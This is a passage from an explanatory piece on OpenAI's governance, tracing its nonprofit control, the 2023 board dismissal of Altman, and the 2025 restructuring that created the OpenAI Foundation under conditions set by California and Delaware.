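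Such structures have faced their hardest test at OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled it from the start, and after 2019 the company capped investors' returns so that profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it had the legal authority to do so but lacked the staff and investor support it needed to uphold the decision.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the cap on profits and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company and the right to appoint the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee kept the power to stop a release. The company also agreed that,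 on questions of safety, its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

On paper, this last rule is stronger than the duty of an ordinary benefit corporation, which may weigh safety against profit. But two state governments made it a condition of OpenAI's restructuring, and they can sue the company if it breaks the terms. The founders' original structure relied on directors who shared their beliefs, but the parts of it that survived in 2025 did so largely because public officials insisted on them.
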